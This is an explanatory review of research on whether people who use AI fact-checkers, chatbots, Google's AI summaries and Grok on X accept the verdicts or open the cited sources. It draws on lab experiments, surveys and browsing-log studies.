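# Do users of AI fact-checkers accept the verdict or read the sources?

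## What does an AI fact-checker show, and what counts as deferring to it?

An AI fact-checker is any system that takes a claim and returns a verdict on whether it is true. Some are built for this purpose. The user types in a sentence from the news, and the tool finds articles about it and labels the sentence true, false or unsure. Others are general chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Grok (the chatbot built into the platform X), which people ask whether something is true. Most systems also show or link to the sources, meaning the articles the verdict is based on, and add an explanation of a few lines or paragraphs.

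Researchers started building AI fact-checkers because human fact-checking is slow. Organisations such as PolitiFact and Snopes employ people to investigate claims by hand, and *The State of Human-centered NLP Technology for Fact-checking* (Das, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a review of the field, cites practitioners who think a check has little effect if it comes after the first few hours. A machine can answer in seconds. Whether the user then opens the source articles or simply accepts the answer is a separate question from how good the answer is.

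A growing minority of US adults get news from chatbots. Pew Research Center's *News Platform Fact Sheet* (2026) found that 15% do so at least sometimes, up from 9% the year before, while 65% say they never do. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), based on a Pew survey six months earlier, found that about half of US adults used chatbots and 13% used them for news. Six in ten said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, which can show a verdict to people who didn't ask for one.

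Across the countries in the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10% of people use chatbots for news weekly, up from 7% a year earlier, and 1% call them their main source. Press Gazette's report on the institute's 2026 data said there was no rise in the UK and US, which seems to conflict with Pew's increase from 9% to 15%. The difference may be partly because the surveys asked different questions (weekly use versus use "at least sometimes") and partly because Pew ran its survey in August, after the institute had published.

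These figures cover getting news, and checking a claim is a narrower activity. The closest number is probably the 33% of chatbot news users who told the Reuters Institute that they ask chatbots to assess how reliable a source is. About a tenth of people get news from chatbots, so that is roughly 3% of everybody. The Reuters Institute's *How the public checks information it thinks might be wrong* reports that, when asked in 2025 where they would go to check a suspicious item, people most often named trusted news outlets, official sources and search engines. People aged 18 to 34 were much more likely than older people to name chatbots.

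### From claim to verdict

In *Believe it or not*, Nguyen, Kharosekar and colleagues (2018) trained a fact-checker on Emergent, a dataset of 300 news claims and 2,595 related articles. The claims they showed testers included "There is a case of Ebola in Kansas City", which is labeled false in the dataset. The system is old, but it is a useful example because it keeps its steps separate.

The fact-checker first searches for articles about the claim and notes who published each. A classifier then estimates whether each article's headline supports the claim, denies it or stays neutral, a task called stance detection. Because the classifier uses only the headline, an article that reports a negative Ebola test in its third paragraph could be counted as neutral or as support. A user who opens the article can therefore learn something that did not affect the verdict.

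The fact-checker then weights each publisher by its record in the training data. Publishers that supported true claims and denied false ones get a higher weight, and each false claim a publisher supported lowers its weight. A second classifier combines the stances and weights into a verdict with a confidence level, such as 80% confidence that the claim is true.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a supporting headline scores +1, a neutral one 0 and a denying one −1. Each score is multiplied by the publisher's reputation, from 0 to 1, and the results are added up. Three gossip sites, each with a reputation of 0.2, report the Ebola case, which adds 0.6. One newspaper with a reputation of 0.9 denies it, which subtracts 0.9. The total is −0.3, so the verdict leans towards false even though three of the four articles support the claim. If a user who thinks less of the newspaper lowers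 its reputation to 0.5, the total becomes +0.1 and the verdict leans towards true. The real classifier learns its weights from data, but Nguyen and colleagues also gave users sliders for reputation and stance, and moving them changed the verdict.

Das and colleagues describe explanation as the fourth and last stage of automated fact-checking, after picking out claims worth checking, retrieving evidence and predicting whether the claim is true. A user who submits a claim has already done most of the first stage, though some sentences cannot be checked at all (their example is that reggae is the most soulful genre of music). Others can be checked in principle but have too little evidence either way, which is one reason a tool returns "unsure". Das and colleagues also point out that the process can be recursive, because a retrieved article may need its own fact-check before anyone can trust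 it.

In newer systems, a language model carries out every step of the fact-check. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) describes a process in which the model splits a complex claim into smaller ones, retrieves and summarises evidence, and then writes a justification that leads to a verdict. *Towards Robust Fact-Checking* (2025) divides the work among four separate components, called agents: one splits the claim, one writes search queries, one finds credible evidence, and one produces the verdict with its explanation.

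The important change for users is in the explanation. Nguyen and colleagues' tool explained itself mainly by showing its evidence in a table. A language model writes prose about the evidence, which can read well even when it misdescribes an article, so users can check it only by reading the article. A fact-checker that uses a language model still weighs publishers, if only in choosing which pages to retrieve and cite, but it doesn't have to show a reputation score.

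### What reaches the user

Research tools show users the most information. In *The Effects of Interactive AI Design on User Behavior*, Shi, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2022) built a mock-up of a fact-checker for claims about COVID-19. The screen shows the claim at the top, the verdict at the bottom, and five articles in between, each with its headline, its publisher, the publisher's reputation and the article's stance. Clicking a headline opens the full article in a new tab. The researchers picked the articles and labelled the stances by hand, and took the reputations from existing datasets. A user can learn a good deal about the evidence from this screen without opening any of the articles.

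A chatbot's answer to the Ebola question would more likely be a paragraph or two of prose, with the verdict in the first sentence and a few links. The user sees which pages the chatbot cited, but usually gets no list of which articles supported the claim and which denied it, and can't see what the chatbot found and left out. Some products also limit the choice of publishers in advance. According to Pew Research Center, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, is launching a chatbot that draws only on publishers the company has rated as reliable and cites them with prominent links.

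The third form is a reply on social media. On X, a user can tag Grok under a post and ask whether the post is true, and Grok answers publicly in the same thread. The answer is short, and many people come across the verdict while scrolling, without having asked for it.

### Trust, reliance and discernment

Reliance means adopting a verdict or acting on it, whether or not the verdict is right. Over-reliance is adopting a wrong verdict, and under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring a right one. These are all behaviors, whereas trust is an attitude. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish trust from reliance in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. The distinction matters because people also rely on a system to save time or effort, so someone in a hurry may go along with a tool they only half trust. The surveys suggest the same gap. Only 44% of chatbot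 users told the Reuters Institute that they trust news from chatbots, so more than half use chatbots without saying they trust news from them.

Ibrahim and colleagues define over-reliance more broadly than this, to also include handing a decision to a system when one shouldn't. By that definition, a person could over-rely on a verdict that happened to be right. The narrow definition has the practical advantage that an experimenter can score it, using only a verdict known to be wrong and a record of what the user believed afterwards.

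Psychologists were studying this kind of error long before chatbots. They called it automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of watching and checking for oneself. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had people do a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People without the aid did better on the monitoring task. Those with it missed events it failed to flag, and followed its wrong recommendations even when other, fully accurate instruments contradicted it. The second mistake is over-reliance in the sense used here, because the correct information was on the panel in front of them, much as the articles are on the screen of a fact-checking tool.

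Discernment measures how well a person separates true news from false. It is the share of true headlines the person believes minus the share of false headlines they believe. Someone who believes 8 of 10 true headlines and 3 of 10 false ones scores 80 − 30 = 50 percentage points. Someone who believes every headline, or none, scores zero. The subtraction matters because a tool can make people warier of all news. If belief in false headlines drops from 30% to 10% and belief in true ones drops from 80% to 60%, the score is still 50, so the tool hasn't helped people tell the two apart.

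### Two questions that come apart

Whether a user opens the sources is a separate question from whether they adopt the verdict. For the Ebola claim, which is false, users who open the sources can adopt the verdict or not, and so can users who don't open them.

| | Adopted the verdict | Did not adopt the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **Opened at least one source** | The tool wrongly labels the claim true. The user opens an article that repeats the rumour, and believes it. | The tool wrongly labels the claim true. The user opens an article, finds that the patient tested negative, and disbelieves the claim. |
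| **Opened no source** | The tool labels the claim false. The user takes its word and scrolls on. | The tool labels the claim false. The user thinks such tools are biased and goes on believing the claim. |

The lower left cell is deference in the everyday sense, and in this example it does the user no harm. The over-reliance is in the upper left, where the user did read, but with a different verdict it could have been in the lower left. Under-reliance can occur in either cell on the right. So the opening rate, the share of cases in which a user opens at least one source, cannot by itself show how often people follow wrong verdicts. The upper left cell is also the hardest to interpret, because the article may have persuaded the user with little influence from the verdict. Adopting a verdict of "unsure" means neither believing nor disbelieving the claim.

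The table's rows also miss some checking, because the tool's links are only one way to check a claim. Another is lateral reading, which means leaving a page to see what other sites say about the claim or its publisher. *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (Wineburg and McGrew, 2019) describes how 10 historians, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluated unfamiliar websites. The fact-checkers left a site almost at once and opened new tabs to find out who was behind it. The historians and students tended to stay on the page, where a professional look or an official-sounding name could mislead them, and they took longer to reach worse conclusions. A user who skips the tool's five articles and searches for the publisher's name is doing what the fact-checkers did, but counts in the table as having opened no source.

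### What the measures pick up

A click is the simplest thing to record, but it shows only that a page opened, not whether anyone read it. Click counts also miss users who scan the five headlines in a research tool, see that four deny the claim, and decide without opening any of the articles.

Reading time and eye-tracking give more direct evidence of whether people read the sources. Shi and colleagues timed how long people spent on the tool and on the articles. They also recorded where on the tool's screen people looked, with separate counts for the claim, the publisher names, the reputations, the headlines, the stances and the verdict. These measures show attention, but a long look at an article could mean careful weighing, confusion, or interest in the story itself, and a person can study the evidence for two minutes and then go with the verdict anyway.

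Self-reports are easy to collect from thousands of people, but they probably make respondents look more diligent than they are. Eddy, Lipka and colleagues (2026), in *Americans’ Complicated Relationship With News*, found that 82% of US adults say they at least sometimes do their own research to check a news story. In the same survey, 79% were at least somewhat confident that they would know how to check one, but only 25% had that confidence in other people. These two judgements can't both be right about the public as a whole. People also count different things as doing their own research. Comparing information from different sources counts for 84%, but 70% also include questioning what major news organisations say, which a person can do without opening an article.

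Changed belief is the most direct measure of reliance, but it needs a baseline. If someone already thought the Ebola story was false and the tool agrees, their final answer will match the verdict even if the verdict didn't influence them. Researchers either ask people what they believe before and after seeing the verdict, or compare people who see it with people who don't, as Nguyen and colleagues did in their first experiment. Neither method shows whether the label, the explanation or an article changed the belief. A study would have to record both what people believe and what they read to show that. Shi and colleagues collected belief ratings before and after every claim but left them out of their published analysis, so their results are about where people looked and how long they read.

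## Do users read the articles when the tool places them beside the verdict?

In experiments, users mostly do read the articles. Shi and colleagues found that people using their COVID-19 fact-checker spent more time in the articles than on the tool itself. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) found that 64% of people opened every document the tool offered. But people who opened the documents still accepted many wrong verdicts. Both experiments also gave people reasons to read that ordinary users don't have.

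### Time spent in the articles

Shi and colleagues brought 40 people into a lab at the University of Texas at Austin and paid them $25 each to judge 24 claims. Eight were true, eight false and eight unsure, meaning partly true or not yet settled. One claim was "asymptomatic people can transmit COVID-19". None of the participants considered themselves experts on the topic. They rated how true they thought a claim was, used the tool for as long as they liked, and then rated the claim again. An eye tracker recorded where they looked.

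Everyone used two versions of the tool, with 12 claims in each. The fixed version only displayed the evidence and the verdict. The interactive version added sliders for changing the reputations and stances, like those in Nguyen and colleagues' tool.

People generally spent longer reading articles than using the tool, and they read for longer when they had the interactive version. To test the second result, Shi and colleagues ranked 40 people by the size of the difference between their reading times in the two versions. The ranks added up to 564 for people who read longer with the interactive version and 255 for people who read longer with the fixed version. If the version made no difference, each sum would be around 410. The effect size is 0.33, which researchers usually call medium. It measures how consistent the difference was across people, not how much longer they read.

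The sliders had a larger effect on how long people looked at the tool (0.71), as expected, since people had to look at the sliders to use them. The sliders may also have encouraged reading, because it is hard to correct an article's stance without knowing what the article says. People did not rate the interactive version as more mentally demanding on a standard questionnaire.

The paper is inconsistent about the first result, that people spent more time on the articles than on the tool. In the abstract, Shi and colleagues write that people using the interactive version spent the most time evaluating whether claims were correct, and that reading the news came second. In the results section, they write that people generally spent more time reading news than using the interface, and in the discussion they say this of both versions. The results section is probably the better guide because it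 presents the measured times, but its comparison of reading time with tool time relies on a chart, and the statistical test only compares the two versions.

Total time also doesn't show how often people check, because an article takes much longer to read than a screen with five headlines. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone spends 20 seconds on the tool for each of the 24 claims and opens only six articles, for 90 seconds each. That person spends 9 minutes reading articles and 8 minutes on the tool, but judges at least 18 of the 24 claims without opening anything. Shi and colleagues don't report how often participants opened articles, so their participants could have behaved like this.

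### Where people looked

The eye tracker counted fixations, the short pauses when the eye takes in what it sees. Most fixations on the tool's screen were on the headlines, followed by the publishers' reputations, then the publishers' names and the articles' stances. The verdict got few fixations, and only the claim's text got fewer.

Someone who looked at the verdict once and believed it would produce the same pattern as someone who looked at it once and dismissed it, so the pattern doesn't show that people ignored the verdict. The verdict is also a single label that takes a glance to read, whereas there were five headlines.

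People looked at the screen for longer when a claim was classed as unsure than when it was classed as true or false. Shi and colleagues think this is because they needed more information. It would be sensible to use the tool this way, putting the most effort into claims where the verdict helps least. Alternatively, the articles about unsure claims may have disagreed with each other more and so taken longer to sort out.

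Shi and colleagues conclude from the reading times that people "did not rely on the system unilaterally" and read the original news to make informed decisions. Reading time alone can't establish this, because someone can read an article to the end and still accept the verdict.

The setting probably also increased reading. The researchers told participants to open an article whenever they thought it necessary for evaluating the claim, and set no time limit. Participants also sat in a lab with an eye tracker pointed at them. But they earned no bonus for accuracy, which may have reduced their effort. Shi and colleagues were surprised by how much people read, and suggested that people with less time might engage more with the AI's output.

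### Did people end up with the right answer?

A later paper by the same team, *True or false?* (Shi and Das, 2023), analyses belief ratings from what is evidently the same experiment, with 40 participants and the same numbers of true, false and unsure claims. The analysis excludes the unsure claims, leaving 640 judgements of true and false ones. In 44% of these, people had the right belief before using the tool and kept it. In 47% they moved towards the right answer. In the remaining 9% they stayed neutral, stayed wrong or moved in the wrong direction.

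Shi and Das take this as a sign that the tool helped people discern misinformation. It may well have, but the figures are weaker evidence than they look. "Moved towards the right answer" includes people whose answer was still wrong, such as someone who went from "false" to "probably false" on a true claim. The study also had no comparison group that judged the claims without the tool, so some of the improvement could have come from having a few minutes to think.

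The bigger problem is that neither paper reports whether the tool's verdict was ever wrong. The researchers labelled the stances by hand, so the verdicts were probably right most of the time. Someone who read all five articles would then usually have reached the same correct answer as someone who read only the verdict.

Shi and Das also looked for careful thought by measuring pupil size, because pupils widen when people make a mental effort. They took the measurements while people read the headlines and compared them with each person's own average. They expected to find more effort where people changed their minds, but overall they found no significant difference between the people who changed their beliefs and those who didn't.

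Shi and Das found that pupils were widest on the top headline and got smaller with each row down the screen. The headlines were in random order, so their content doesn't explain this. They suggest that people pay more attention to whatever is at the top, as with search results. Pupils were also wider on headlines that denied a claim than on headlines that supported it, whether the claim was true or false. All of these measurements come from the headlines, so they don't show how hard people thought about the articles they opened.

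### Documents on the same page

Warren and colleagues showed 208 crowdworkers, people who do short paid tasks online, eight claims each from professional fact-checking sites. A language model had given each claim a verdict and a certainty score based on two documents. Four of the verdicts were right and four were wrong. The documents were on the same page as the verdict, each in a box that people could click to reveal the text.

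These documents were excerpts, much shorter than the articles in Shi and colleagues' tool. The longest was about the length of a long paragraph. Sun, one of Warren's co-authors, reprints all of them in the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which includes a version of the study.

Anyone who read the excerpts could easily have caught some of the mistakes. The model labeled the claim "All tea bags contain harmful microplastics" true with 73% certainty, although the first document contains the words "Yes, but not all tea bags". It also labeled true the claim that Cristiano Ronaldo was the only captain at the Euro 2020 football tournament who didn't wear a rainbow armband, although according to the second document he was one of many captains who wore normal armbands.

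Warren and colleagues randomly assigned people to three groups. One saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of what made the model more or less certain, and the third saw only a sentence restating the verdict and the certainty score.

Of the 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened no documents at all. For comparison, Warren and colleagues cite earlier experiments with links to outside pages, in which the figure was between 10% and 28%. The results for the three groups were:

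| | No explanation | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who opened both documents for every claim | 83% | 57% | 55% |
| Decisions that people said they based on the documents | 68% | 71% | 65% |
| Right predictions that people used | 73% | 76% | 71% |
| Wrong predictions that people used | 36% | 39% | 32% |

The clearest effect is in the first row, where 83% of people without a written explanation of the evidence went through all of it, compared with 55–57% of those who had one. Because people were assigned to groups at random, the explanations very likely caused this difference. Those who didn't go through everything may still have looked at most of the evidence, since skipping one document out of sixteen was enough to drop them from the count. Warren and colleagues suggest that an explanation, alone or with one document, often seemed like enough to decide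 on.

The tea bag claim shows what can go wrong when someone reads only the explanation of the verdict. The explanation accurately quotes a sentence from the first document, which says that the vast majority of brands use mesh bags containing 20–30% plastic, but leaves out the words directly before it, "Yes, but not all tea bags". Someone who didn't open the document would have had no reason to suspect that it contradicts the claim.

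The explanation of uncertainty for the same claim had the opposite problem. It listed three passages from the documents, including the one about not all tea bags, all of which were reasons to doubt the verdict, but the model's answer was still "true", with 73% certainty. Some participants in this group said the explanations were contradictory or hard to understand. The group as a whole accepted fewer wrong predictions than the group with verdict explanations (32% against 39%), but Sun reports no statistically significant difference in over-reliance among the three groups.

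The second row of the table shows what participants said they used. After each decision, they ticked all the kinds of information they had based it on. Across all the groups, they ticked the documents for 68% of decisions, the explanation for 52%, the AI's verdict for 41% and their own knowledge for 20%. Almost everybody opened documents, but by their own account about a third of their decisions weren't based on them.

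### Opening the documents and still accepting a wrong verdict

People could tell right predictions from wrong ones to some extent. Overall, they accepted 73.4% of the right ones, but also 35.7% of the wrong ones, even though the documents were one click away.

Failing to open the documents can't fully explain why people accepted wrong verdicts. In the group without explanations, at least half of the accepted errors came from people who had opened both documents for every claim. These people made up 83% of the group, and the group as a whole accepted 36% of the wrong predictions. Even if the other 17% had accepted every wrong prediction they saw, they would account for less than half of the accepted errors.

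The comparison between groups supports this. The group without explanations was much more likely to open all the documents, but was no better at avoiding wrong predictions. Perhaps the extra documents added little to what the explanations quoted, or perhaps people didn't read them closely.

The certainty score may have misled people as well. Participants used 63% of the predictions with a certainty above 50%, but only 47% of those below it. The score didn't indicate whether the AI was right, because Warren and colleagues had chosen the claims so that two of the four right verdicts and two of the four wrong ones had high certainty. It was reasonable for participants to rely on the score, since they were told that it showed how confident the system was in its prediction, and weren't told that it would be uninformative in this experiment.

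The 35.7% also needs careful interpretation because participants chose between "use AI prediction" and "do more research", rather than between "true" and "false". Someone who picked "do more research" on a wrong verdict may have spotted the error, or may just have wanted more information. Declining 64% of the wrong predictions therefore doesn't mean that people recognised 64% of the errors. Declining a right prediction may likewise have been ordinary caution. Participants could also ask for more research without having to do it, unlike actual users.

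Sun also compares decisions that people said they based on the documents with decisions where they didn't mention them. People went with the AI in 50% of the first group and 64% of the second. Reading the documents may have made people rely less on the AI, but they chose when to use them. If they did so mainly when a verdict already seemed doubtful, the doubt would explain both the reading and the lower agreement. One participant described doing this: "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". The figures also combine right and wrong predictions, so they don't show whether people who used the documents were better at catching mistakes or just more cautious about everything.

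The results on trust fit that comment. People who trusted the system more reported using the documents less (a correlation of −0.29) and the explanations more (0.26). Both correlations are fairly weak, and trust accounts for only about 8% of the variation in reported document use. Because Warren and colleagues measured trust at the end, the effect could run in either direction. For example, someone who opened the tea bag document and saw the mistake would have good reason to trust the system less afterwards.

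Warren and colleagues also report that trust correlates positively with following the AI's advice across all participants, but negatively within each of the three groups. It is therefore unclear from these figures whether people who trust the system more also follow it more.

### Why people read so much

Several features of Warren and colleagues' design made reading more likely, most obviously that the documents were short and already on the page. Users could open one with a click and read it in perhaps half a minute, without leaving the tool, waiting for a website to load or searching a long article for the relevant passage.

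The researchers also left out the publishers' names so that people's existing opinions of them wouldn't affect the results, and told participants to assume that all the documents were reasonably reliable. This removed a common shortcut for chatbot users, who may see that an answer cites a well-known newspaper and decide not to click. In this experiment, participants had to open a document to judge it. They complained about the missing names, and some tried to work out how reliable a document was from its format, its language or whether it contained statistics.

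(In the tea bag case the names were not really hidden. Both excerpts come from companies that sell plastic-free tea bags, and both mention the company in the text. A reader could notice that the author had something to sell, but only after opening the box.)

The question participants had to answer may also affect whether they read the articles. Warren and colleagues first tried the experiment on a handful of people, who thought aloud as they judged whether a claim was true or false. After three sessions, the researchers saw that people often concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI's verdict and explanation. That makes sense, because the documents contained what they needed and there was no time limit.

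This was a problem for a study of AI advice, so the researchers changed the task. They asked participants to imagine that their job was to release assessments of claims and to decide whether they could rely on the AI's prediction or needed to do more research first. They also limited participants to five minutes per claim. In two more sessions, participants paid more attention to the AI.

The change was meant to draw attention away from the documents, but the new task still encourages people to read them. It asks people to judge whether the AI is reliable, and the natural way to do that is to compare its verdict with the evidence. Most people who ask a chatbot about a news story want to know whether the story is true, and nobody has asked them to assess the chatbot. The list of information sources that participants filled in after every claim may also have reminded them to read the evidence,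 since "evidence" was one of the options.

The pilot involved only five people, too few to show how large the effect of the wording is. It does suggest that the same person, given the same documents, might read them closely or hardly at all depending on what they think their task is.

### From the experiments to ordinary use

People spent time on the sources in both experiments, even though the designs differed in many ways. Shi and colleagues used full articles that opened in a new tab, while Warren and colleagues used excerpts on the page. Only one tool showed the publishers' names and reputations. One group worked in a lab with no time limit, and the other worked online with five minutes per claim. It therefore seems unlikely that any one of these features explains the result, and it is reasonable to expect that most people will look at sources that are a click away when asked to assess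 a claim.

These results may depend on people having been asked to take part. In both experiments, the researchers chose the claims, paid participants and told them that they could open the sources. Warren and colleagues' participants took an average of 30 minutes for eight claims and the accompanying questions, or just under four minutes per claim. Somebody who comes across a reply from Grok while scrolling through X is unlikely to spend that long on it.

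People also bring their own opinions to claims they encounter in daily life. Warren and colleagues asked participants to set aside what they already knew and treat each claim as new, and more than half the time participants had never heard the claim before. Neither experiment was designed to test users who badly want a claim to be true or who are using the fact-checker to win an argument. Such users might read the sources more closely than paid participants would, hoping to find a mistake, or might stop at the verdict because it was the one they wanted.

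## Do people follow the links in chatbot answers and social media replies?

People mostly don't follow the links. They open links to other websites much less often than they open documents built into a fact-checking tool. In the most detailed experiment, people clicked a link in about a quarter of the answers that had links. In browsing records from ordinary Google searches, people clicked a link in the AI summary on about 1% of the pages that showed a summary. The main studies of Grok on X didn't measure whether people opened links.

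### An experiment with links

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 US adults eight factual questions, each with an answer from "Theta", a fictional system they described as a prototype similar to ChatGPT. The researchers had prepared the answers in advance with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine, to control what each answer contained. Half of the answers were right, half included a paragraph of explanation, and half included three links. Every participant saw each of the eight combinations once.

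The questions were trivia, such as "Do more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil?" (The answer is no, since about half do.) Kim and colleagues only used questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so most participants' first guess was probably wrong. Participants could click the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web themselves. The task resembles a fact-check, though not of news, because a system gives a yes or no and links to the evidence for someone who doesn't know the answer.

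When an answer had links and no explanation, people clicked at least one link 28% of the time. When it also had an explanation, they clicked 25% of the time if the answer was right and 22% if it was wrong. This drop is small enough that it could be due to chance, but Warren and colleagues also found that explanations reduced reading.

Clicking varied a lot from person to person. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on anything, while 45 clicked for all four of the answers that had links. Those 45 were 15% of the sample but accounted for 57% of the cases in which anyone clicked. Most participants either never clicked or clicked every time, so the average click rate of about a quarter describes most of them poorly.

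### How unread links could reduce over-reliance

Most people ignored the links, but adding them made people less likely to agree with wrong answers. When answers had no explanation, people agreed with 78% of the wrong ones without links and 68% with links. When answers had an explanation, the figure fell from 83% to 77%. People agreed with right answers slightly more often when links were present, so the links didn't simply make them more suspicious of everything.

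Part of the reason is that the minority of people who click can raise the average. When Theta was wrong and there were no links, people still got the question right 19.5% of the time. When there were links, they got it right 37.0% of the time if they clicked one and 24.2% if they didn't. People clicked a link for a quarter of the wrong answers that had them. If those who clicked would otherwise have done no better than anyone else, they account for slightly more than half of the improvement.

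The rest of the improvement came from people who opened nothing. It may not be real, because a rough calculation suggests that chance could produce the gap between 19.5% and 24.2%. If it is real, the web addresses may have helped. Participants could see, for example, that one link led to the page on Brazil in the CIA's World Factbook, and some addresses contain the article's title, which can reveal the answer.

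People spent longer on answers with links, but nearly all of the extra time came from those who clicked. Clickers took 2.1 minutes per question, compared with 1.1 for people who ignored the links and about 1.0 when there were no links. Kim and colleagues suggest that links may encourage slower and more careful thinking, but that explanation doesn't fit the non-clickers very well.

Links also made people more confident, including when Theta was wrong. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, links raised average confidence from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale. Some participants wrote that sources made an answer more credible, and one called missing links "a red flag". Most people opened no links, so much of the added confidence probably came from just seeing them. The links in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Kim and colleagues warn that broken or useless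 links might make a bad answer look trustworthy.

When Theta was wrong and people opened a source, they still gave the wrong answer 63% of the time. They may have opened only one of the three links and not found the relevant fact on a long page.

### Twelve students and nine chatbots

Kim and colleagues controlled the answers tightly, but this made their study less realistic. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 undergraduates use nine real chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. The students read answers to general questions, such as why leaves change colour in the fall, and judged how accurate the answers were. The researchers didn't mention the references to the students, and recorded when they clicked on one or hovered over it, which brings up a preview in most of the chatbots.

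ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction with the answers was mostly above 4 out of 5. Ouyang and Narechania see a possible "trust gap", in which people accept answers without checking them. That may be right, but the students could also have been satisfied because the answers were good. Students who remembered some biology could judge an answer about autumn leaves without opening a source.

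Twelve people are too few to estimate how often users in general click. If 3 out of 12 people do something, the true share in the population could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 57%. The problem is worse if clicking is as uneven as in Kim and colleagues' experiment, where about one person in seven clicked every time. A sample of 12 would contain one or two such people on average, but it could contain none or four by chance, which would change the result a lot. The differences between the nine chatbots are even less certain. Ouyang and Narechania call the study preliminary.

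It is also unclear whether the 12% is a share of references or of answers. ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer, so if students clicked on 12% of the references, they made about one click per answer. If they clicked on something in 12% of the answers, they opened nothing in about seven answers out of eight. The paper describes the rates as "consistently low", which fits the second reading better, but it doesn't define them.

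### Clicks from Google's AI summaries

Browsing records show what people do when no researcher has given them a task. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) uses the March 2025 browsing records of 900 US adults who had agreed to let an app track them. They made 68,879 different Google searches, and 18% of these produced an AI Overview, the summary Google places at the top of some results pages. The typical summary was 67 words long.

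People clicked a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits to pages with a summary. They clicked an ordinary search result in another 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. They were also more likely to stop browsing altogether after visiting a page with a summary (26%) than one without (16%).

The 1% is probably a little too low. Pew inferred clicks by comparing the next page a person visited with the links in the summary, but it collected those links by rerunning the searches in April, when some summaries may have changed. It also counted only the first three links. But if a page appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results, Pew credited the click to the summary, which would raise the rate. These errors would have to be very large to bring the rate close to the quarter that Kim and colleagues found.

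The comparison between pages with and without summaries is harder to interpret, because Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of search, especially questions. People may only want a short answer to those searches. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, reanalysed the Pew data to allow for the length and wording of each search and for how often each person clicked in general. The differences remained, though the researchers say their data can't show that the summaries caused them.

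A newer experiment measured how Google's AI summaries affect clicks on ordinary search results. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 people in the US who installed a browser extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed the summaries and moved the other results up to fill the gap. On searches that would trigger a summary, people who saw it clicked on an average of 0.38 ordinary results per search, compared with 0.61 for people whose extension had removed it, so the summaries cut these clicks by 38%. People without summaries were just as satisfied with their searches. Summaries had also become much more common, appearing in about 42% of searches.

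(The 0.38 looks far higher than Pew's 8%, but it is an average number of clicks, to which one search can contribute several. Pew counted only the next page a person visited. Agarwal and Sen also excluded people who didn't browse much.)

Pew's data covers searches of all kinds, and few of them can have been fact-checks. Only 5% of the summaries linked to news websites. Someone who looks up a film's running time has little reason to open the source. If a person made 100 searches that produced a summary, used one to check a rumour, and opened a source only for that one, their rate in Pew's data would be 1%, even though they checked the evidence every time they had a claim to check. The logs would look the same if people opened sources at random and almost never for rumours. The 1% shows that people rarely open cited links in everyday searching, but it is weak evidence of what they do in the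 few searches where opening them matters most.

People report clicking much more often than the logs show. In the Reuters Institute's six-country survey, *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), 33% of those who had seen AI answers in search results said they always or often clicked the links. If a third of people clicked a link in even one summary in ten, the overall rate would be above 3%. The survey and the logs cover different people and countries, but respondents very likely overestimated their own clicking.

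The same caution applies to chatbots. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reports from the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey that 42% of people who use chatbots for news say they always or often click through to the original stories. That is only 4% of everyone surveyed, since the large majority don't use chatbots for news. Asked why they click, chatbot users most often said they wanted more detail (51%), but they were more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they wanted to verify the news or find out about its source. This suggests that people open links selectively, when they have doubts, even if they do it less often than they say.

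### Asking Grok about a post on X

Unlike Google's logs, X's public records show people asking an AI to check specific claims. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and to Perplexity's account on X between February and September 2025. These made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots, and most were about politics, economics and current events. According to the news site Indicator, some version of "is this true" was the most common message people sent to Grok in its first six months on X.

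*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) covers a sample of 169,137 requests of every kind, in many languages, from March to May 2025. A language model sorted them by purpose. About 18% were requests to verify something, 37% were requests for information, and others were requests to settle a debate or make a joke. The 18% is more than twice the share Renault and colleagues found, probably in part because the two teams defined a request differently and covered different languages and months.

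Four out of five requests to Grok were replies to another person's post. Bobek and colleagues found that 77% of users asked Grok only once, and described its adoption as shallow. But they had only a sample of Grok's replies, so someone who asked ten times could easily appear in the data only once.

The best evidence on the answers comes from *Fact-check?*, by Wack and Patrick Warren (2026), who is not the Warren of *Show me the evidence*. They collected 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026 that contained phrases such as "is this true" or "fact-check this". This was a 10% sample, so people were making roughly 8,000 such requests a day in total. Grok typically answered within a minute.

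Grok usually gave users a clear verdict. It judged 40% of the posts it answered about to be true and 38% to be false, gave a mixed answer for 20%, and declined to judge 2%. However, the language model that Wack and Warren used to sort the requests classed about a quarter of them as rhetorical or not really asking anything, such as when someone tags Grok to mock the post's author.

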